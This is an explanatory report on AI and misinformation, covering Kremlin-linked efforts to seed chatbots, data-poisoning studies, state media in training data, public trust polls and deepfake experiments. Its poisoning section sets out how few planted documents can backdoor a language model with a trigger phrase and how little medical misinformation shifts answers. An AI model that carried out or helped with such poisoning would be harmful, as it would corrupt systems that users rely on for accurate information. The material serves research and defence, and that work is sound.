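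The Pravda network is a group of nearly 300 websites that pose as news outlets and translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk. Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot and the fake Meloni quotes* reports, for example, that eleven of the sites repeated a claim that Human Rights Watch had counted 450 Ukrainians dying every month while crossing the river Tisza to avoid conscription. Ukrainian officials said 70 people had died in illegal crossings across all the country's borders.

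In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from the network in 33% of their answers. It argued that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with text for them to train on or find in searches. NewsGuard also pointed out that such falsehoods often appear on websites with few readers, which would make more sense if the text were meant for machines. But unread articles can also raise a site's search ranking or make it look genuine, as the French agency's and DCWeekly's did.

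Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed the report in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full list of questions or its scoring rules, had used obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and had counted some answers that identified the claim as disinformation. On 22 April 2025 they ran their own test from Manchester and Bern, putting 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok four times from each city, for a total of 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known falsehoods, and five matched details that hardly anyone except the Pravda sites had published.

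Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim, and Gemini gave 14 of them. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers, or 8%. Fourteen of those answers were to NewsGuard's questions, 20 were to the team's own narrow questions, and none were to questions about the well-known falsehoods. Four of the 34 used the site to support a false claim. Most of the others warned the user in some way, but about a third presented the Pravda version as one side of "conflicting reports".

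Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids explain these citations better than grooming does. They reasoned that successful grooming should affect answers to all kinds of questions, while a data void should affect only answers to questions that reliable sources have not covered. They think ordinary users will rarely meet the problem, because it takes a very specific question, a neglected topic and a failure of the chatbot's safeguards. They also warn that exaggerating the threat can help Russian propagandists justify their budgets.

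The study is good evidence that the network had little effect on these chatbots, but weaker evidence about what the network's owners want. Someone who deliberately targeted chatbots would also succeed mainly in voids, since planted text has the least competition there. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could aim at voids, but doubt that this one did, because the sites translate everything, including stories that Western media have covered thoroughly. That argument is reasonable, though translating everything is also an easy way to be present in any void that opens. Chatbot answers cannot show what the owners intended, but instructions or accounts from inside the network might.

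The test was also small, covering 13 questions on a single day. Repeating a question four times shows more about how much the answers vary than about how chatbots would answer other questions. Gemini contradicted itself in about 17% of comparisons between repeated answers. But NPR's test a year later is consistent with the earlier findings, since AI answers and ordinary search results cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at largely similar rates. The dispute matters more for explaining the problem than for fixing it. Leaving known Pravda sites out of a chatbot's searches would help whether or not anyone had aimed them at chatbots, but it would do nothing about a new site or a video on X.

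### Falsehoods in the training data

Counting citations is a poor test of the other half of the grooming theory, that models learn planted falsehoods during training, because a model could repeat such a falsehood without citing anything. Researchers have therefore added bad text to training data, which they call poisoning, to test how much it takes to change a model.

Alber and colleagues planted medical falsehoods in a language model's training data for *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, misinformation made up only 0.001% of the training data, and harmful answers to questions designed to draw them out increased by 4.8%. The model's scores on standard language tests did not change, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

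In a training set of a trillion tokens, 0.001% is 10 million tokens, or about 10,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each. The French agency's 70 news sites published almost 9,000 articles, so an operator could produce roughly that volume. However, a published article may not end up in a training set, because developers select and filter what they collect.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the number of planted documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed about the same as the training set grew. About 250 were enough for every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those documents were about 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

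The behaviour was very simple, as the model just produced gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. The result probably does not carry over directly to beliefs about the world. Little else in the training data contains such an artificial phrase, so the planted documents fill something like a data void. A false claim about a famous politician has to compete with thousands of accurate articles, while one about an obscure town councillor might not. Anthropic also notes that the main obstacle for attackers is getting their chosen text into the training data.

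### State media and the language of the question

A government that controls its country's press can get its messages into training data without planting them, because its newspapers and broadcasters already produce much of the text in the country's language. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues examined CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They searched its Chinese documents for runs of five words that also appeared in articles the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24% in some cases.

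To find out whether state-coordinated articles change a model's answers, researchers trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on additional articles of this kind. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, gives an example in which the original model called China an autocracy and the retrained one called it a democratic country. The researchers caution that models respond most strongly to the text they were trained on last, so the same articles scattered through a full training set would probably have less effect.

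They then compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine raters, working blind, judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. If the language had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%.

Across 37 countries, models also tended to favour the government more in the local language where the press was less free. The researchers later found the same pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.5.

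The comparison between countries is a correlation, and countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways. The retraining experiment supports the proposed cause, but nobody outside the companies can check what the commercial models trained on. The study also measured how favourable the answers were rather than whether they were true, and a favourable answer, such as praise for a country's railways, may be accurate.

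NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in seven languages and counted non-answers as failures (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025, *AI Misinformation Monitor*). The chatbots failed most often in Russian (55%) and Chinese (51%), compared with 43% in English. But the rate was 48% in Spanish and 34% in French, so state control of the press can explain only part of the difference between languages.

Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence models in this way, though they expect governments to try. Fact-checking articles can also enter training data, and Wack and other researchers found that they may then greatly improve a model's answers about a false claim, according to NPR. That helps with old falsehoods that keep returning. If a false video is released two weeks before an election, no developer will have trained a new model on the correction by polling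 day, so the correction has to reach users through retrieval.

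## Public trust in AI systems

A false answer from a chatbot does harm only if the person who asked for it believes it or acts on it. In some 2026 surveys, about three-quarters of users say they trust the answers they get, while in others most people say they have little trust in AI. These results are compatible because the pollsters asked different people different questions.

### What pollsters ask about

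A person who says they trust AI may mean that its answers are accurate, that the technology is safe, that the companies behind it behave well, or that they are willing to use it. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* concerns accuracy. In August 2025, Pew surveyed 5,153 US adults and asked those who had seen AI summaries above search results how much they trusted the information. YouGov (2026) asked Americans in February 2026 about their trust in AI in general. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. Business Ghana's *As more Americans adopt AI tools* describes a 2026 US poll on how often people trust AI-generated information.

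| What Americans rated | Answers that count as trust | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information in AI search summaries | At least "some" trust | 53% of those who had seen them | Pew Research Center |
| AI in general | A fair amount or more | 35% | YouGov |
| Businesses' use of AI | "A lot" or "some" | 27% | Gallup |
| AI-generated information | Most or almost all of the time | 21% | Business Ghana |

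The highest and lowest figures both concern information, so the subject of the question can't explain the gap between them. Much of the gap probably comes from the answer options. Pew's 53% includes everyone with "some" trust, and only 6% trusted the summaries a lot. Pollsters can also ask questions that have little to do with accuracy. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) measures whether people trust AI brands "to do the right thing", which could make respondents think of privacy, jobs or the chief executive.

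The largest study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The study, a project of the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found that only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, although 66% used AI regularly.

### Trust and reliance

At least some of those regular users must rely on systems they are unwilling to trust. A person who acts on an answer without checking it is relying on it, even if they tell a pollster that they don't trust the system.

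Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2026), in *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine countries, including the US, Japan and Argentina, between 14 August and 28 September 2026. Among people who asked AI factual questions, 75% trusted the answers. Trust was about the same among people who asked it for advice (76%) and slightly lower among those who got news from it (72%). But in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026), Simon reports that only 21% used AI because it gave more reliable information than other sources, while 64% used it because it gave faster and easier answers.

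It can be sensible to use a source without trusting it much. If p is the chance that an answer is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong one and k the cost of checking, then checking is not worth the trouble when

(1 − p) × L < k

Suppose one answer in ten is wrong and checking takes five minutes. A bad recipe might waste 20 minutes, so not checking wastes two minutes on average, which is less time than checking takes. A wrong dose of medicine could do so much more harm that checking is worthwhile even if only one answer in a thousand is wrong. High use and low trust are therefore not alarming if people check the answers where a mistake could do serious harm.

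The New Times reports that in the Melbourne and KPMG study, 66% of respondents said they rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they have made mistakes in their work because of AI. These figures are self-reported, and some respondents may not remember or may not want to admit what they did.

Estimates of how often people open the sources behind an AI answer vary considerably. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 9% of people across 27 markets used chatbots for news, and that 4% of everyone surveyed, or roughly four in nine of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the original source. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) gives a lower figure, with only one in four ChatGPT users saying they click through to links. Browsing records suggest that people check even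 less often. Library Learning Space reports that Pew analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that people who got an AI summary in a Google search very rarely clicked on the sources it cited. This contrast is a reason to be wary of what people say about their own checking, although search summaries are not chatbots and someone who ignores the links may also ignore the summary.

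### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is at a given task. Someone can easily trust the same system too much on one task and too little on another. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time when it explains official health advice and 55% of the time when it answers questions about that morning's local rumours, and a resident of the reservoir town gives every answer a 75% chance of being right. She overestimates its accuracy on rumours by 20 points, so she may accept the planted story about the parasite. Because she also underestimates its accuracy on health advice by 20 points, she may ignore a correct explanation of how long to boil water during a real boil-water notice.

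If she asks both kinds of question equally often, her average trust and the chatbot's average reliability are both 75%. A pollster who asked her one general question about AI would conclude that her trust exactly matched the chatbot's reliability.

Different products can also deserve different levels of trust. Huo's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (2026) reports that AI search summaries did worse than chatbots in a propaganda test by NPR and NewsGuard. A person who avoided chatbots but believed search summaries would have trusted the less reliable product, at least on the 15 stories tested. Such people may not be rare, since *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults that 60% read AI search summaries and only 49% used chatbots.

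Knowing more about AI may bring trust closer to the right level, which does not always mean raising it. Simon and colleagues gave people true-or-false questions about AI and found that, after controlling for awareness of AI tools, those who scored higher trusted and used AI slightly less. Knowledge of AI's limitations accounted for the difference. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of respondents did not feel they understood AI, or when and how it is used.

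### Use has grown much faster than trust

Most of the long-running surveys show that AI use has risen rapidly while attitudes have changed little or worsened. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) draws on five years of Pew surveys, and the table compares its figures with those from the other surveys.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
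| Weekly use of generative AI, six countries (Simon and colleagues) | 34% (2025) | 51% (2026) |
| Use of chatbots, US (Gottfried and colleagues) | 33% (2024) | 49% (2026) |
| Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, US (Gallup) | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, US (Gottfried and colleagues) | 62% (2024) | 67% (2026) |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life, US (Faverio and Kikuchi) | 37% (2021) | 50% (2025) |

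Pew changed its question about chatbots between 2024 and 2026, so the growth in that row is approximate. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so the trend depends on the starting year. Trust in businesses' use of AI also remains a little higher than in 2023 and 2024. Ipsos (2026), which surveys 32 countries, finds that attitudes have hardly changed since a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was released.

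An average can also move, or fail to move, because of who is using AI. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 20% of people trusted news from chatbots, including 44% of users and 17% of non-users. With 10% of people using chatbots for news each week, these figures fit together:

0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 17% ≈ 20%

Now suppose that the share of people who use AI systems triples to 30% and the new users keep their old opinions. Overall trust stays at 20%, but trust among users falls from 44% to 26%. If the new users instead become as trusting as the existing ones, overall trust rises to 25%. Researchers could distinguish a loss of trust from an influx of less trusting users only by surveying the same people again.

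Greater familiarity with AI does not guarantee greater trust in it. Two-thirds of Americans under 30 use chatbots, a larger share than in any older group. Yet in Gallup's survey, the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20% in a year. They may well find chatbots' answers useful and still object to how companies use AI. Ipsos found that people under 35 were the most likely to be nervous about AI (52%) and also the most likely to be excited about it (56%).

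### Differences between countries

The countries that trust AI most tend to use it most. Australia is near the low end for both. HCAMag's *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use* (2025) reports that 50% of Australians use AI regularly and 36% are willing to trust it, both well below the averages for all 47 countries in the Melbourne and KPMG study. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* reports that emerging economies lead in trust.

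The Reuters Institute also found that more people used chatbots for news in markets where trust in them for news was higher, and that this link was stronger than the same link for social media. The institute suggests that people choose to open a chatbot for news but come across news on social media while doing other things, so they need less trust to keep seeing it there. That is plausible, but it is unclear whether trust leads people to use chatbots or whether they start using them for convenience and come to trust them when the answers seem good.

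Some of the differences between countries may have little to do with AI. Edelman (2026) interviewed nearly 34,000 people in 28 countries online in October and November 2025 for its annual survey of trust in institutions such as business, government and the media. China and the United Arab Emirates scored highest on its index, with 80 points, and India scored 74. In countries where people say they trust most institutions, they may also say they trust AI, and people in some countries may be more likely to give pollsters positive answers. Online interviews also miss people without internet access, who are more common in poorer countries.

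Confidence in regulators varies even more. ISCA, Singapore's professional body for accountants, reports that 81% of people in Singapore trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the US. In a related Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in early 2025, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 37% trusted the US and 27% trusted China (*Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, 2025). People who expect the state to catch unsafe products have a reason to try AI without knowing much about it, so trust in AI may partly be trust in its regulators.

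### Jobs, privacy and accuracy

Misinformation is only one reason to distrust AI, and the most common worries in American surveys are about other things. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure. Edelman (2025) also emphasised deep unease about employment in a poll of five countries.

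These percentages can't be ranked, because a person may think that AI will destroy jobs without worrying about their own. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) allows a fairer comparison. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues asked the half of US adults who never use chatbots about five possible reasons. Sixty per cent said a major reason was lack of interest, 54% said it was concern about how their personal information would be used, and 45% said it was that they did not trust chatbots to give accurate information.

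Even these doubts differ from a fear of deliberate misinformation. A non-user might have heard that chatbots invent court cases without knowing about Russian fake think tanks.

### Whether misuse lowers trust in AI

Between 2025 and 2026, companies exposed several influence operations that had used their chatbots, and Americans' trust in businesses' use of AI fell. This evidence does not show that one caused the other. Among adults under 30, trust fell by 10 points in the same year that the share expecting AI to reduce jobs rose by 13 points. Worry about work could explain the fall just as well, as could many other events that year.

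Other people's misuse of a chatbot doesn't give users an obvious reason to distrust it. A French advertising agency had Claude write slanted articles, but users can infer little from this about whether Claude will correctly explain a tax form to someone who asks in good faith. It is a better reason to distrust unfamiliar news sites. The case is different when a chatbot repeats a planted falsehood in an answer, because then the chatbot itself has failed the user.

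Experiments can separate these causes by deciding at random who sees an error. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey did this in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), where people chose between forecasts from a statistical model and forecasts from a person. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. People seem to forgive the errors they see a machine make less readily than those they see a person make.

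Misuse of AI can apparently increase trust in it when nobody notices the misuse. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that people often fail to notice a chatbot's errors. In experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, trust in AI rose more among people whose chatbot had promoted a theory than among those whose chatbot had debunked one.

These results suggest that misuse lowers trust only when people find out about it. The evidence is thin, because forecasting models are not chatbots and neither experiment tested how people react to news that propagandists have used a chatbot. Researchers could test this directly by showing some people such a report and others a report about an honest mistake or an unrelated subject, then measuring their trust in chatbots' answers, their trust in the companies and how often they check the answers. They would also need to repeat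 the measurements weeks later, since a reaction to one article may fade as quickly as other effects of reading do.

### The European broadcasters' study

Public broadcasters have been the most prominent in arguing that AI errors endanger trust. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) extended a BBC study from February 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, including the BBC, assessed answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news, in 14 languages.

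The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context and whether an answer separated opinion from fact. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers and major inaccuracies 20%. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* describes the 45% as the share that misrepresented the news, which is too strong if readers take it to mean that 45% were false. Major inaccuracies in one answer in five are still a poor record for a news service, but the journalists did not put the same questions to search engines or to people, so the study can't show whether users would have done better elsewhere. The broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for audiences and have used the findings to press regulators to act.

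MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* quotes Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's media director, as saying that people who don't know what to trust end up trusting nothing. DW's director general made a similar prediction. The study measured the quality of answers, not trust, so it doesn't directly support either prediction. All four assistants have gained newer models since October 2025. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

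When the BBC announced its study with the EBU, it reported that just over a third of UK adults trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of news, and that people who saw errors blamed news providers as well as AI developers. If a chatbot wrongly attributes a story to a local paper, the paper may therefore lose some trust for a mistake it did not make, and the chatbot may lose less than it should because the paper shares the blame.

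### Believing too readily and refusing too readily

One worry is that people will believe an answer because it is fluent. Most people who use AI for factual questions trust the answers, few seem to open the sources, and people talking with a persuasive chatbot judge its accuracy poorly. The finding that 56% of people have made mistakes at work because of AI comes closest to showing actual harm, but it does not measure how serious the mistakes were.

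The opposite worry is that people will refuse to use a system that would help them. About half of US adults never use chatbots, and 45% of these non-users (about 23% of all adults) give distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a major reason. Some of them would probably benefit from using chatbots, which handled foreign propaganda better than search engines did in NPR's test and have weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories through conversation. But most non-users gave several reasons, and many who doubt chatbots' accuracy might still not use them if that doubt went away. Someone who reads a good newspaper and asks a pharmacist about medicines may also lose very little by not using a chatbot.

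The evidence for excessive belief is stronger because it includes what people did as well as what they said. However, neither group of studies compared each person's trust with the accuracy of the answers that person received, so neither can show that the trust was misplaced. The two problems also largely affect different people. Many non-users already think that AI makes mistakes, so a general warning would tell them nothing new. Regular users need to know which particular answers to check.

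## Public trust in news and in genuine evidence

Fakes can do harm even when nobody believes them, if they make people doubt true reports. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) describes experts' fear that AI-generated campaign advertisements would make American voters doubt genuine material too. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* that trust in news had been falling in many countries since 2015. Chatbots could speed up this decline, though they did not start it.

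### How fakes weaken belief in true reports

Imagine a reader who judges news items only by whether they look real. Let g be the share of all items that are genuine, a the chance that a genuine item looks real, and b the chance that a fake does. The chance that a real-looking item is genuine is then

ga / [ga + (1 − g)b]

Suppose 950 of 1,000 items are genuine and 90% of those, or 855, look real. If half of the 50 fakes also look real, they add 25, so 855 of the 880 real-looking items, or 97%, are genuine. The table keeps a at 0.9 and changes the share of items that are genuine and the share of fakes that look real.

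| Share of items that are genuine (g) | Chance that a fake looks real (b) | Chance that a real-looking item is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 97% |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 95% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% |

Raising b from 0.5 to 0.9 makes fakes look real as often as genuine items do, but it lowers trust by only two percentage points because fakes are so rare here. Increasing the number of fakes lowers trust much more, provided that readers see the extra ones.

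But readers have to guess g. Someone who wrongly believes that half of all news is fake will use the last row and give every real-looking item a 50% chance of being genuine, when the true figure may be 95%. Exaggerated fear of misinformation therefore does damage by itself, because that person may ignore accurate news without ever having seen a fake.

Items that look fake are also genuine more often than a suspicious reader might expect. With the numbers in the first row, 95 genuine items and 25 fakes look fake, so 79% of the items that look fake are genuine.

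Readers can limit the damage from misinformation by estimating separately how much of each source's content is accurate. A reader may think that half the posts in a Facebook group are false and still expect nearly everything in the local paper to be accurate. But if a fake site copies the paper's design, the reader may not know which estimate to use.

Adena and colleagues tested whether people could tell a genuine news photograph from an AI-generated picture of the same scene. They showed 2,870 UK adults an article about protests in California from The Conversation, an outlet that academics write for, with either the original agency photograph or the AI picture. When neither had a caption, 47.2% of those who saw the photograph said that AI had made it, as did 45.8% of those who saw the AI picture. For this pair of pictures, then, looking real to readers was no evidence of being genuine. The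 survey offered no "unsure" option, so many of these answers were probably guesses rather than firm suspicions.

Adena and colleagues found that showing people an AI-generated picture instead of the genuine photograph did not make them less willing to sign up for the news outlet's newsletter. But people who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, even if they had seen the genuine photograph. The researchers conclude that these beliefs drive behaviour. However, they did not assign the beliefs at random, and they asked about the picture only after people had decided about the newsletter. Someone who already disliked the outlet might both turn down the newsletter and suspect its pictures.

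### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) worked with the Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ), a respected Munich daily with about 285,000 online subscribers, to observe what readers did after a lesson in how convincing AI fakes are. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, SZ invited subscribers by email and 1% of its website's visitors by pop-up to take a quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 94% were subscribers.

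The researchers randomly gave each person one of two quizzes. The treatment group saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which ones AI had generated. The control group saw three pairs of genuine pictures and had to say which countries they came from. Comparing the groups let the researchers separate the effect of learning about AI fakes from the effect of doing any quiz for the newspaper. The treatment group got 28% of its answers right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while the control group got 88% right.

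| Outcome | Difference between the treatment and control groups |
|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation | +0.3 standard deviations |
| Trust in news | −0.1 standard deviations |
| Daily visits to SZ over the next three days | +2.5% |
| Subscribers retained after five months | +1.1 percentage points |

The fall in trust was small. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) give results for each outlet in slides from July 2026. Trust in SZ fell by 0.019 on a scale with a maximum of 3, equivalent to one reader in 50 lowering their rating by a point. Trust in public broadcasters, the tabloid *Bild*, X, Instagram and TikTok fell by 0.02 to 0.05. Readers still rated SZ at about 2.9 and X at about 0.2.

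The increase in visits was also small and did not last. Readers visited the site 4.7 times a day on average, and the AI quiz added about 0.11 visits a day for three days. After the fifth day, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The increase came from people who already read the paper often, while light readers did not change their habits.

The effect on subscriptions was more valuable to the newspaper. After five months, about 4% of the control group had cancelled, compared with 3% of the treatment group, which the researchers describe as a drop of about one-third. They estimate that the retained subscribers would bring in an extra €456,000 a year. But they could follow only about 6,000 subscribers, so the gap is roughly 35 people, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. The gap also kept widening for months after the effect on visits had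 faded, which is a little odd. Part of it may be luck, or the quiz may have left some readers slightly more reluctant to cancel whenever they next thought about it.

Nearly all of these readers subscribed to the paper and gave it almost the highest possible rating, so the result does not show how people who distrust newspapers would react. SZ also supplied the quiz, which may have made the paper look like a helpful guide to AI fakes. One of the researchers was a data scientist there. All the fakes were pictures, and readers might respond differently to false text.

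A February 2026 survey of 1,683 other people found no lasting effect on concern or trust. Nearly all of them gave SZ the maximum rating, so this group was even more loyal than the first.

The team has also run a larger experiment, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025). In September 2025, it divided about 150,000 SZ subscribers, up from a planned 100,000, into three groups. One group received an email with an article and quiz about recognising AI-generated videos, another received an email with a different SZ article, and the third received no email. Comparing the last two groups should show how much an email from the newspaper increases reading, regardless of its topic. The registry lists the trial as completed, but neither it nor the July 2026 slides give results. The trial may not reveal much about trust because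 its main outcomes are browsing and subscriptions.

### Why people may read more of what they trust less

Campante and colleagues explain their results with a model in which readers want accurate information. Every outlet's reports contain some error, and demand for an outlet falls as its error grows. AI fakes increase an ordinary outlet's error by Δ, but they increase the error of an outlet that can filter out some of them by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1.

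Suppose a newspaper has an error of 2 and a social media feed an error of 6. If AI fakes add 3 to the feed, its error rises to 9. If the newspaper keeps out two-thirds of the added error, its error rises only to 3. Readers now have reason to trust both less, but the newspaper's advantage over the feed has grown from 4 to 6. If the newspaper kept out none of the fakes, its error would rise to 5, its advantage would stay at 4, and people might read less news.

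Campante made the same argument to Nieman Lab, saying that trustworthiness becomes valuable if it becomes scarce. beSpacific reposted the interview as *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*. In a longer version of the model, trusted outlets can also charge more. The experiment does not support this prediction, because the quiz did not change how much readers said they would pay.

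Some details do fit the model. Visits to political and economic news increased in some groups of readers, while visits to sports articles did not. The quiz also had a bigger effect on visits among people who found it hard, although they may differ from the others in other ways.

The trust ratings can't show whether readers thought SZ had kept out more fakes than its rivals. Trust in SZ fell about as much as trust in X or Instagram, measured in standard deviations, which seems to be evidence against the model. But most readers had already given X the lowest rating, so its average could not fall much further.

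Even if the model is right, it predicts a benefit only for outlets that readers already trust. A new local website may report just as carefully as SZ, but readers have no reason yet to think that it filters out fakes. Fear of AI fakes could therefore help established newspapers while hurting honest newcomers.

### Warnings that breed general doubt

The SZ quiz showed readers that they could not recognise fakes, but did not teach them how to do better. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested a similar warning on 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to produce a fake news story that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. A second group watched a video about using the same tools to make a poem and a picture about a car made of potatoes. The third group watched nothing.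 Everyone then saw eight news items, four genuine and four AI-generated fakes, and said whether each event had happened.

The video warning about disinformation raised the odds of calling an item fake by 16%, so someone who would have called 50% of items fake would now call about 54% fake. The effect was similar for genuine and fake items. Discrimination (d′) was 0.12 in the group that saw no video and 0.14 in the group that saw the disinformation video, so the warning seems to have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling genuine items from fake ones.

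This evidence is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The analysis behind the 16% figure seems to treat a person's eight answers as if they came from eight different people, which would make the result look more certain than it is. When Tulin and colleagues calculated one response-bias score (c) per person, the groups did not differ significantly. The potato-car group also fell between the other two and did not differ clearly from either. It is therefore unclear whether the warning about disinformation mattered or any reminder of what AI can do would have had the same effect.

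Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, studied the same side effect with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, shortly before ChatGPT's release. On an imitation Facebook page, the treatment groups saw two posts containing fact-checks, advice on spotting false or biased news, or news reports about misinformation. Participants then rated three true claims and two invented ones on a scale from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate).

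In the United States, fact-checks that named the source of a false claim lowered belief in invented claims by 0.352 points, but also in true ones by 0.106. News reports that warned about misinformation without explaining how rare it is lowered belief in invented claims less, by 0.142 points, and in true claims slightly more, by 0.125. In Poland, such reports left people less able to tell true claims from false ones. None of the posts had a clear effect in Hong Kong.

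Whether a warning improves people's beliefs overall depends on g, the share of claims that are true. If the effect carries over to everything a person reads, the fact-checks do as much harm as good when

(1 − g) × 0.352 = g × 0.106

This gives g ≈ 0.77. If 95% of the claims people encounter are true, they lose almost six times as much belief in true claims as in false ones. This calculation treats every mistake as equally harmful, though, and one false belief about a vaccine could do more harm than doubts about ten minor news stories. The fact-checks may also have had less effect on claims that people encountered in other settings.

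When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the Americans again a week later, both the benefit and the harm had disappeared. Most of the posts had not changed trust in journalists, scientists or other institutions even initially. In a later correction, Hoes and colleagues disclosed funding from Facebook's owner, Meta, which has an interest in how platforms deal with misinformation.

The effect of a single warning wears off within a week, but people who follow the news may see several a week. Tulin and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not test repeated exposure. If the effects of repeated warnings add up, the damage could be much greater than these experiments show, but people who hear warnings constantly may also stop paying attention to them.

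People may be able to learn to recognise AI-generated pictures without losing trust in real ones. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) compared five short lessons among 1,200 Americans and measured their responses to real and fake pictures separately. The lessons improved recognition of fakes by up to 13 percentage points and maintained trust in real pictures.

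### The liar's dividend

General doubt helps anyone who wants people to disbelieve something true, a benefit that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the liar's dividend. According to a Brennan Center essay, they theorize that learning about realistic fakes makes people more willing to believe a false claim that a genuine recording is AI-generated.

Suppose a real leaked email shows the mayor of the reservoir town agreeing to hide a failed water test. The mayor can apologise, which confirms the story, or stay silent and hope people lose interest. The mayor can also deny writing the email, or go further and claim that AI wrote it. That claim gives supporters a reason to disbelieve the story, but it may backfire if someone proves the email is genuine.

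If G is the support gained when the lie survives, L the support lost when someone disproves it, and q the chance of that happening, lying beats silence when

(1 − q)G > qL

If the mayor would gain 10 points of approval from a successful lie and lose 20 from an exposed one, lying raises the mayor's expected approval as long as the chance of exposure is below one-third. Language models could increase the gain by making the excuse more plausible. An email also has no voice or face for experts to examine, which may keep the chance of exposure low.

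*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely claiming that a real scandal is fake. Its five survey experiments, run between February 2021 and November 2022, included 15,287 American adults. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive. In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see either no response from the politician or a false claim that the story was fake. In one version of the claim, the politician said, in effect, that nobody can know what is true any more, and in the other, the politician blamed political opponents. The researchers then asked whether participants would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

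| Claim | Text, four experiments combined | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what is true | +0.17 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Opponents are to blame | +0.21 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

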